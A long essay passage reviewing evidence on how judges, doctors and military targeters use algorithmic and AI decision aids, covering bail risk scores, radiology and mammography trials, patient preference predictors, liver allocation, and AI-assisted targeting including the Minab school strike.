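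One of those objectives seems to have been leniency towards the young. Young people reoffend more often, so youth raises the score, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because a 19-year-old seems less to blame than a 40-year-old. Virginia's judges regularly gave young defendants less punishment than their scores implied, but this only partly offset the tool's effect. The Washington Informer reports that defendants under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated after the tool was adopted, and that their sentences grew 12% longer relative to those of older defendants.

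The Virginia overrides are the most likely in these studies to reflect moral judgment. The judges could see the high scores, consistently departed from them in the same direction, and had a recognised principle for doing so. Some may also have doubted that the young defendants were as dangerous as their scores suggested, and sentencing records can't show how many did. But a judge who knew the exact risk could reasonably have made the same choice.

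Judges may also follow a recommendation to protect themselves. If a judge releases someone who then commits a serious crime, the press and voters may blame her, but she can answer that the official tool recommended release. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in Kentucky where judges received recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations made lenient bail decisions 30% to 40% more common in marginal cases, separately from any effect of the risk scores. According to the Minneapolis Fed, Kentucky's system classed 13 points as moderate risk and 14 as high, so one point could change a defendant's category while hardly changing the prediction.

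Albright thinks recommendations protect judges from some of the consequences of their mistakes. Her results fit that explanation, although court records don't show whether judges feared those consequences. If she is right, some judges follow a tool without changing their estimate of the risk or their view of how much risk is acceptable. Albright also found that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for black defendants than for white defendants with the same score, so the protection seems to have benefited white defendants more. The judges may have relied on facts that the score leaves out, but it would be hard to justify the gap with a moral principle.

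### How many judges beat the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measures how well bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city did when they overrode an algorithm. The data cover 62 judges and 37,855 cases. The judges jailed 12% of the people the algorithm recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

The study compares each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, to separate skill from strictness. If a judge releases 85% of defendants because she cares a great deal about liberty, the study compares them with the 85% whom the algorithm rates as safest. If she identifies risky defendants as well as the algorithm does, the two groups will miss court or face new arrests equally often, however lenient she is.

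About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm on this test. On average, their overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. An estimated 69% did worse than if they had chosen whom to release at random, though that figure has a wide margin of error. The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm.

The better judges did not override the algorithm more often than the others, and both groups used the algorithm's inputs in much the same way. They differed in how they used other information. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker ones gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, although such an address was a weak predictor of misconduct. Former police officers were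 less likely to be among the better judges, but years of experience made no clear difference.

Angelova and colleagues also looked at what happened after a judge heard a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. Such a case is alarming but says almost nothing about the next defendant. Over the following four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate did not clearly change. The weaker judges therefore jailed some people because of someone else's arrest, perhaps out of fear or worry about blame.

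These results are strong evidence of prediction mistakes, because a general preference for liberty or for safety could not produce them. Greater concern about serious crime doesn't explain them either. When the researchers weighted each type of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The more accurate judges also tended to be racially fairer, so the inaccurate judges were not giving up accuracy for fairness.

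But the study assumes that judges should consider only the risk of misconduct, as the law in that city requires. If a judge jailed a single man with a 10% risk and released a mother with a 20% risk because her children needed her, the study would count this as poor prediction even if the judge knew both risks exactly. Most judges still did worse than the algorithm when the researchers repeated the analysis for defendants of different races, ages and levels of education, and for charges of different severity, but none of those checks would detect concern for a defendant's children.

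The judges also usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes. The study is therefore better evidence about what judges add to the information in a written report than about what they might learn from listening to a defendant.

### Two trials of the same assessment

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, the tool used in Boone County. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), a court employee numbered cases as they arrived, which made it essentially random whether the judge saw the assessment. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* The judge's decision differed from the tool's recommendation in 30% of cases where the judge had not seen it. Seeing the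 recommendation raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points but did not make the decisions significantly more accurate.

An accurate decision here means requiring cash bail from people who would otherwise miss court or face a new arrest, and from nobody else. Always following the recommendations would have led to more unnecessary bail than the judge imposed, especially for non-white defendants. If the aim is to prevent missed court dates, the evidence favours the judge when one unnecessary bail order is considered at least 1.63 times as bad as one failure to require bail from someone who then misses court. If the aim is to prevent arrests for violent crime, the threshold is 0.35. The evidence is inconclusive below these thresholds, and it does not favour the recommendations at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

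This result differs from those in New York and the mid-Atlantic city, where the algorithm did better than most judges. The Wisconsin assessment is a simple points system, while the New York algorithm used machine learning. The Wisconsin comparison also tested the county's recommendations, including the locally chosen thresholds, whereas the other studies compared judges and algorithms at equal rates of release or detention. A tool can rank people well and still give poor recommendations if its thresholds are too strict. The Wisconsin judge may also have been unusually good. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate how biases among a larger set of judges could change the estimated effect of the scores.

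In Utah, judges were harsher than the tool. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 9,855 cases in four counties, where judges decided from files without a hearing. The tool recommended release without cash bail for about 65% of defendants. Judges ordered it for 18% when they had not seen the tool's assessment and 24% when they had.

Imai and colleagues also point out that a risk score predicts what a defendant will do if released without bail, but not whether bail would change that behavior.

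| | Would be rearrested without bail | Would not be rearrested without bail |
|---|---|---|
| **Would be rearrested with bail** | Bail makes no difference | Bail causes an offence |
| **Would not be rearrested with bail** | Bail prevents an offence | Bail is unnecessary |

A risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to offend, but not how bail would change that likelihood. A judge may override the tool and release a high-risk man because she thinks bail would do nothing to stop him offending. She may still agree with his score and have no special sympathy for him.

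The Utah trial could measure how the assessment changed judges' decisions, but whether the change was an improvement depended on how bad the researchers assumed cash bail to be for the defendant. Judges who had seen the assessment imposed cash bail less, so the worse the researchers assumed it to be, the more often those judges' decisions came out better in the calculation.

### Language models as judges

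Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested a language model on the Wisconsin cases. They gave Llama 3 the facts that the assessment uses, told it to weigh the risk of unnecessary jail against the risks of missed court dates and new crime, and asked for a decision with reasons. Its decisions were harsher and less accurate than the judge's. Llama 3 is far weaker than the models of late 2026, and it had much less information than the judge, so the result is weak evidence of what a current model could do with a full case file.

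In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The case had no later outcome against which to check the decisions. Its four versions varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Only precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, while the judges had responded only to sympathy. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model behave more like the judges, but none worked.

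Experience may explain more of the difference between the judges and the model than the model's lack of feelings does. Students have feelings, yet those in the same experiment behaved like the model. A student wants to show that she knows the rule, while a judge with twenty years' experience may feel free to look for the result she thinks is just. The model learned from text in which lawyers mostly justify results by citing rules, so it may have learned how judges explain their decisions rather than how they reach them. In the original experiment, by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, the judges' written reasons did not mention the defendant's character.

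The experiment shows that sympathy can influence experienced judges, but not that it improved their decisions. People who think moral decisions need feeling could see the judges as humane, while people worried about noise could see them as biased, since a war criminal's likeability does not lessen the harm to his victims. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, Posner and Saran (2025) conclude that AI should support judges in ways that respect the unique value of human judgment. That conclusion depends on the judges' departures from precedent having some value, which the experiment could not test.

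In a 2026 follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 a dispute about which state's law applied to a car accident. GPT-5 reached the legally correct answer every time, while federal judges did so about half the time. This is good evidence that the newer model can apply legal rules accurately. The judges' results are harder to interpret, because some judges may have misunderstood the law and others may have stretched it to reach a result they thought fairer.

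Some judges and scholars want to use language models for the narrower task of finding out what the words of a contract or statute ordinarily mean. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, criticise the hope that this would make judging more objective by leaving fewer choices to the judge. A judge still has to choose the model and word the question, and either choice could change the answer. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, argue that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers.

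### What courts allow

Courts generally allow judges to consult a risk score but not to treat it as the decision. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a judge may consider a COMPAS score at sentencing if other reasons independently support the sentence. It also required reports containing the score to include a warning to judges about its limitations. Stevenson and Doleac (2023) list Alabama, Hawaii, Idaho, Illinois, Nebraska and Oregon among the states that use some form of risk assessment at sentencing.

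Rules on language models make a similar distinction. Interim guidance for US federal courts, issued in July 2025, cautions judges against delegating core judicial functions such as deciding cases. Guidance for judges in England and Wales, updated in October 2025, allows AI to help with tasks such as summarising text but advises against using it for legal research or analysis. It also holds judges personally responsible for anything issued in their name. In 2022, China's Supreme People's Court barred AI from making decisions in place of judges. The European Union's AI Act treats software that helps judges interpret facts or apply the law as high-risk, but exempts purely administrative uses.

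Courts have been experimenting with software for administrative work, such as checking whether filings follow court rules. In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, Lat suggests trying AI decisions in minor cases if everyone involved consents, and says he would have accepted a "judge-bot" for his own traffic ticket.

Keeping the decision with a judge does not ensure that she checks the machine's output. In October 2025, two US federal judges acknowledged that members of their staff had used AI tools to prepare court orders containing serious errors. In both cases, the court had issued the draft before the usual review.

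## Evidence from medicine

Diagnosis is mostly prediction, and doctors, unlike bail judges, can often check a prediction, for example with a biopsy. Hospitals are therefore a good place to study how well people and machines predict together. Choosing a treatment depends on what the patient values as well as on prediction.

### Radiologists with a better predictor

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients. With each X-ray, the radiologists saw an image classifier's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. The classifier was trained on more than 220,000 X-rays but had no access to patients' histories. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

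The classifier was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists saw its predictions, they moved their estimates towards them but on average became no more accurate. Accuracy improved when the classifier predicted with confidence that a condition was absent, but fell when its prediction was uncertain. Seeing the clinical history did make the radiologists more accurate on average, so they had useful information that the classifier lacked.

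The researchers trace this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the classifier too little weight compared with their own opinion, and they treated its prediction as independent evidence, although both opinions came from the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a faint shadow leads a radiologist to put this patient's chance at 30%. The classifier also gives 30%, based on the same shadow. This adds no new information, so her estimate should stay at 30%. If she treats the prediction as independent evidence, she counts the shadow twice and raises her estimate to 62%. If she gives the classifier only a quarter of that weight, roughly as the radiologists did, her estimate rises to 38%, which is still too high.

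Unless training can correct these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues advise sending most cases either to the classifier alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. The right split depends on a judgment about how bad a missed diagnosis is. A radiologist's reading costs about $10, so if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the classifier should handle almost every case alone. If a missed diagnosis is bad enough, radiologists should take part in about half of cases.

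Radiologists may learn when to trust a system they use every day. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists while a hospital system introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the clots that the software flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. Each radiologist's monthly number of scans nearly doubled, and patients' death rate did not change. The growing agreement could mean that radiologists had learned when the software was right, or that they had stopped checking. The death rate is too blunt a measure to rule out the second explanation. Some radiologists rejected half of the flagged clots while others accepted nearly all of them, so a patient's diagnosis could still depend on who read the scan.

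### Breast screening

The clearest success is the MASAI trial in Sweden, where two radiologists read every mammogram in standard screening. The trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women either to standard screening or to screening in which software gave each mammogram a risk score. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* explains that the score determined whether one radiologist or two would read the mammogram, and that the software also marked suspicious areas for them.

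With the software, radiologists had 44% less reading to do and found more cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives the rates as 6.4 per 1,000 women with it and 5.0 without. The trial's main outcome, which took longer to measure, was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round. In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* a rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it.

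That difference could be due to chance. The researchers aimed to show that the new system would lead to at most 20% more interval cancers. Their margin of error ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the system narrowly met that standard. The evidence on sensitivity was stronger. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with the software and 73.8% without it, and 98.5% of women without cancer were correctly cleared in both groups.

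However, sensitivity can rise because screening finds harmful cancers earlier or because it finds harmless ones. The software helped to find 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared before the next screening round. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have surfaced later, and some might never have caused any harm. Most of the extra cancers were invasive but small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The European panel takes this as a sign of real benefit. Two years of follow-up can't show how many women had treatment they didn't need, or settle how much needless treatment a programme should accept for each life it saves, which is a matter of judgment.

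The Swedish system divided the work better than the chest X-ray experiment did. The programme decided in advance which scans needed a second reader, so radiologists did not have to work out how much a risk score should affect their effort. A person still read every scan. The task was also narrow, and mistakes came to light within a couple of years. But the radiologists also saw the software's marks, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from the marks and how much from the sorting.

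*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a system in Germany in which an alert prompts a radiologist to look again if she calls a scan normal but the software rates it as highly suspicious. She has already formed her own opinion by then, so the software can't anchor her first reading. The cancer detection rate was about 18% higher with the software, but radiologists chose when to use it, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised one.

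A British trial is testing whether software can replace the second reader of mammograms altogether. It will enrol 700,000 women at 30 sites (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*).

### Doctors with language models

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where software marks suspicious areas in an image. Language models have a broader use, which is to suggest possible diagnoses, tests and next steps from a description of the patient.

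The first well-known trial was discouraging because doctors gained almost nothing from access to a model that diagnosed better than they did. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. The half who could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources scored 76% and the others scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

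Poor use of the chatbot was one possible reason, so a second group of researchers built a version of GPT-4 designed for collaboration. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 trial with 70 clinicians, the doctor and the model each assessed the case independently, and the model then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Doctors scored 85% when they saw the model's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% for doctors using ordinary sources and 90% for the model alone. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance, so the trial does not support the common advice to give one's own answer before seeing a machine's.

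*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested how errors in a model's advice affect doctors' diagnoses. The researchers gave 44 doctors in Pakistan advice from ChatGPT on six cases, and planted errors in three of the cases for half of the doctors. The doctors who received the errors scored 73%, against 85% for the rest. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, which evidently did not protect them from being misled.

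Written cases leave out most of what makes medical practice hard. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. The study, in which OpenAI took part, used an OpenAI language model that read clinicians' notes as they worked and interrupted only when it detected a possible problem. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not clearly differ between the two groups. As with the German alert, the clinician decides first and the tool flags only likely mistakes.

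Trials of treatment advice are harder to interpret. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors answered open-ended questions about what to do next in five cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. The researchers say these questions have no clear right answer, so they had a panel of experts agree on a marking scheme. A high score therefore means that a doctor chose what the experts would have chosen. No actual patients took part, so none could express a preference, such as avoiding another operation. The trial shows that a model can reproduce experts' judgments, but not that those judgments would suit the patient.

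All these models are older and weaker than those of late 2026. A stronger model would probably raise the scores, but because it would make fewer errors, doctors would have less reason to look for them.

### Colonoscopy without the software

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for and removes adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. In a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials, it raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied deskilling, the loss of a human ability through reliance on a machine, by examining how doctors who have used the software perform when it is off.

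Four Polish centres introduced the software in late 2021 and used it only on certain dates. The researchers compared examinations done without it in roughly the three months before and after its introduction. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). This is a drop of 6 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

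The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men. The drop remained after the researchers allowed for age and sex, but a comparison of two periods can't rule out other changes. Doctors may have been busier in the second period and had less time to look. The study counted 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with and without the software, even though it left out the first 100 at each centre after the software arrived. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

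Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience to lose a skill. They may instead have grown used to the software's marks and looked less carefully on days without them. If so, the remedy is to restore their attention, perhaps by having them regularly work without the software, rather than to retrain them. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* presents a study by Okumura and colleagues as reassuring, because the doctors in it seemed to learn from the software over time.

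A doctor who has stopped searching can't catch what the software misses. This matters even if a hospital never switches the software off, though the hospital might not care because patients do better with the software than they did before.

### Predicting what a patient would have wanted

A patient in a coma can't tell her doctors whether she wants to stay on a ventilator. Usually a relative decides, and in many countries the relative is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* distinguishes two parts of this standard, the question of what the patient would have decided and the moral claim that doctors ought to follow that decision. A machine could attempt to answer the question because it calls for a prediction, even though the prediction is about a person's judgment.

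Relatives are often wrong about what treatment a patient would want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in hypothetical illnesses, and the people who would decide for them tried to guess their answers. Across 2,595 such pairs, the guesses were right 68% of the time, according to *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults*. Accuracy was 79% for questions about the patient's current health and 58% for questions about dementia, which is not much better than chance. A single informal conversation about the patient's wishes did not improve accuracy. *I Wish I Knew* reports that formal planning doesn't reliably improve it among couples either.

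Even these percentages can overstate how well relatives know what patients want. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs of patients and relatives considered whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. Relatives guessed right 96% of the time, but 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so answering "yes" for everyone would have been more accurate.

A patient preference predictor uses the same advantage. The 2007 paper that described the 16 studies also tested a single rule, which assumed that people want life-saving treatment if it gives them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise don't. The rule was right about as often as relatives were. In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a fuller version, which *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes. Researchers would survey large numbers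 of people about their circumstances, values and treatment preferences, and a statistical model would estimate what someone of the patient's age, religion, education and so on would most likely want.

Critics object that such a model treats the patient as a member of a group. If doctors withdraw a woman's ventilator because most churchgoing widows of 80 would refuse it, her own reasons have played no part in the decision. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) responded by proposing a language model trained further on the individual patient's own writing and past choices. Their later defence, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, compares this model to a "digital psychological twin".

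*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues against the personal version, and its title suggests a dilemma. If a woman never wrote about ventilators, her emails give the model little to learn from, and if she did, her daughter can read the emails. The dilemma doesn't cover every case, because a model might find a pattern across thousands of messages that no relative would have time to read. But a language model also answers fluently when it has no relevant evidence. It may then draw on what people in general have written and express it in her style, so the family would again get a group average, this time without knowing it.

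### Whether a correct guess is a choice

Even if the predictor were always right, some people would still say that relying on it did not respect the patient's autonomy, because autonomy means making one's own decisions rather than getting the result one would have chosen. Similarly, a perfect forecast of how a citizen will vote would not justify filling in her ballot for her.

Unlike a voter, a patient in a coma can't choose, so the objection that a prediction isn't her own choice is weaker in her case. Her daughter's guess isn't her choice either, and it is wrong about a third of the time. The objection is stronger against using a predictor for someone who can still speak, or as an excuse not to ask people while they can. To address it, a patient could decide in advance whether doctors may use a predictor, which data it may use and whether her daughter may overrule it. Doctors who acted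 on the prediction would then be carrying out something she had actually chosen.

Accuracy is also limited because people change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. A model trained on a healthy 60-year-old woman's emails might predict very well what she thought about dementia at that age. If she has dementia at 85 and seems content, whether her earlier view should bind her is a moral question that her relatives face with or without a model.

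The other main argument for predictors is that they could ease the distress of relatives. In a 2011 review, Wendler and Rid found that at least a third of people who make treatment decisions for others suffer stress, guilt or doubt, sometimes for years. A son who learns that his mother would very probably have refused the ventilator may find it easier to let her die. But a prediction could also add to the distress of a son who goes against it, or who follows it and later wonders whether it was right.

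*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* interviewed 26 people who had made these decisions. Of these, 21 supported the idea of a predictor, but many thought that they, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine the outcome. Some feared that hospitals would use predictors to refuse expensive care. The other five would not use one because they had based their decisions on what was best for the patient, not on what the patient would have chosen.

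*Predicting patient reported outcome measures* reports that preference predictors had not yet been used in patients' medical decisions, so the claims about relief remain untested. In a trial, researchers could randomly give some families a prediction and later compare their distress with that of other families. They could also measure how often families overrode the prediction, but they could not establish whether an override was a mistake, because only the patient could say.

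### A score for sharing out livers

Several patients may want the same scarce organ, so their own wishes don't settle who should get it. Before 2018, doctors at British transplant centres allocated most donated livers among their own patients. The National Health Service then began to offer most livers to named patients across the country according to a statistical score, the Transplant Benefit Score. It predicts how long each patient would survive over the next five years with and without a transplant, and ranks patients by the difference.

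An invented example shows what the five-year limit does.

| | Woman aged 30 | Man aged 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life without a transplant | 3 | 1 |
| Years of life with a transplant | 40 | 10 |
| Years gained | 37 | 9 |
| Years gained within the first five | 2 | 4 |

When a score counts survival only up to a fixed limit, a liver can go to a man even though a woman would gain four times as many years from it. In 2023 Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* that no patient under 45 could score high enough to get priority, however ill. One practical reason for the limit is that records of longer survival are scarcer. The limit can also be defended morally, because the man would die within a year without the transplant, while the woman can wait for another liver.

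Doctors who object to the score do so because it gives no weight to anything that happens after the fifth year. Their objection would stand even if its forecasts were exactly right for both patients. The hospital software that predicted cost instead of illness had the same problem, but here the developers' choice affects who lives. Under the old system, a doctor who thought the young should come first could act on that view for her own patients, and a colleague elsewhere could do the opposite. Now each has to persuade a national committee to change the formula.

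## Evidence from military targeting

Armed forces also use software to rank people and places as targets for attack. It is much harder to find out whether this software improves decisions than whether hospital software does, because armies keep secret which strikes involved AI and nobody runs randomised trials of military strikes. An army may also never learn that it killed the wrong person.

### From sensor data to a strike

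American officers divide an attack on a moving target into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Planners also keep lists of fixed sites such as bases and bridges, which they may prepare years before a war, and attacks on these sites go through roughly the same stages.

| Stage | What software can do | What people have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Set the aim | Compare plans | What is worth killing for |
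| Detect | Mark vehicles, people and buildings in images | Where to look |
| Identify | Search databases and score how likely someone is to be a fighter | Whether the force may attack this person or place, and how much evidence is enough |
| Rank | Put targets in order | Which targets matter most |
| Plan | Suggest weapons and estimate civilian deaths | Whether those deaths would be excessive |
| Approve | Assemble the file | Whether to strike at all |
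| Assess | Compare images from before and after | How hard to look for civilian dead |

The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians and attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Software may estimate that a strike would kill four people in the flat next door, but whether four deaths are excessive depends on what the strike would achieve and how much that is worth. Even when a strike is lawful, a commander can hold back, just as Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, chose not to shoot an enemy soldier who was running while holding up his trousers.

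The US military's Project Maven supports most of these stages. It has two main parts, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026). Image-recognition models, trained on huge amounts of drone footage, detect and label objects. The Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, puts data from drones, radar, satellites and written reports on a single screen. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, used Claude through Maven to generate targets in Iran.

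Detecting a vehicle is much easier than knowing who is inside it. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 night raid by American special forces on the Syrian compound of the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat later told NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died, and he lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim. If his account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the fatal mistake was treating the men in it as fighters.

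Israel has used two systems in Gaza that come closer to naming a target. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack, while Lavender scores people. Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers whom the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed for *+972 Magazine* in 2024. They told him that it used surveillance data to rate almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and that it marked as many as 37,000 people. The army began to rely on it after checking several hundred names and finding about 90% of them correct. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of those people were not militants.

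The officers also described two numbers that commanders had chosen. One was the score above which a person counted as a militant, and lowering it produced more targets. The other was the number of civilians an attack was allowed to kill. Early in the war, they said, this limit was 15 or 20 for a junior militant and over 100 for a senior militant commander. By choosing these numbers, commanders decided in advance, for thousands of cases, how much evidence was enough and how much civilian harm was acceptable. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man.

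The Israeli military disputes this account. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people to attack. It also says that analysts must examine each target independently and that officers weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike. The officers' accounts broadly agree, but without the targeting files nobody outside the army can establish how often analysts really examined the targets.

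### How people respond to a targeting aid

An independent examination adds little if people tend to accept the machine's output regardless. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for this tendency with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified an aircraft as belonging to their own side or the enemy. They then saw a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer.

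People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its help. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and the researchers' description of the aid's competence also affected how people used the aid. Horowitz and Kahn measured people's knowledge but did not assign it, so the pattern doesn't prove that teaching people a little about AI makes them too trusting. Armies still have reason to test their training courses before relying on them, especially as 20 hours of AI training did not protect the doctors in Pakistan from bad advice.

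As in the drone simulation with the robot adviser, the participants were answering a factual question with no lives at stake.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, gets closer to real conditions by using a detailed replica of an AI decision-support system for military targeting. With a replica, researchers can know which targets are genuine and can change the machine's output while keeping everything else the same, which they can't do with the records of a real war. But a replica can't easily reproduce the effects of a week without sleep or pressure from a commander to find more targets by morning.

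### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Iranian state media put the number at 168, according to the Associated Press article *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

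A fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council published the most detailed public findings in September. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) reports that the mission identified an American Tomahawk missile and found that the school was hit twice, first on the lower floor and then on the upper floor, where children had gone between the strikes. The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, and that neither a stray missile nor an attack on the base next door caused the damage.

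Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that the mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report. The US government has not directly accepted responsibility but has said that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck.

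The missile seems to have hit its intended target, so the mistake came earlier, when the military classed the building as part of the base. Sources told KEYT that outdated intelligence was at least partly to blame.

In September, Bloomberg described an unreleased Pentagon review of the strike, citing officials involved in it. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an openly partisan newsletter article, summarises Bloomberg's report, which describes three failures that made one another worse.

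The intelligence was years out of date. American databases listed the compound as a military site, but by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base. A satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. One analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database. The school was also easy to find in public sources, since it had its own website and had been online for years, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

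The Pentagon had also cut the staff who might have caught the error. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had gone from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the site before the strike. The Pentagon's main centre for this work went from 40 staff to nine during 2025, The Intercept (2026) reported in July. *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that top commanders had wanted to keep the programme intact when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth consulted them. The Pentagon's watchdog later recorded warnings from military officials that the cuts increased the risk to missions as well as to civilians, The Intercept (2026) reported in May.

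The third failure was relying too much on AI under time pressure. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. With Maven, staff built and vetted lists of proposed targets in minutes, a task that used to take hours. Some people at Central Command reportedly expected the software to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it didn't.

### What the software contributed

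The newsletter's headline overstates the findings by saying that the Pentagon blamed AI for the strike. No public evidence shows that Maven or Claude picked out the school. The database had listed the site as military for years, and a person working from the same entry could have made the same mistake. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

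The staff reportedly expected Maven to flag a bad entry, which is a clearer sign of trouble. Students in the flight simulator experiment similarly missed many of the events that their computer aid failed to report. If Maven was never designed to check the age of intelligence, the lack of a warning was no evidence that an entry was current, but people under pressure could easily take it as reassurance.

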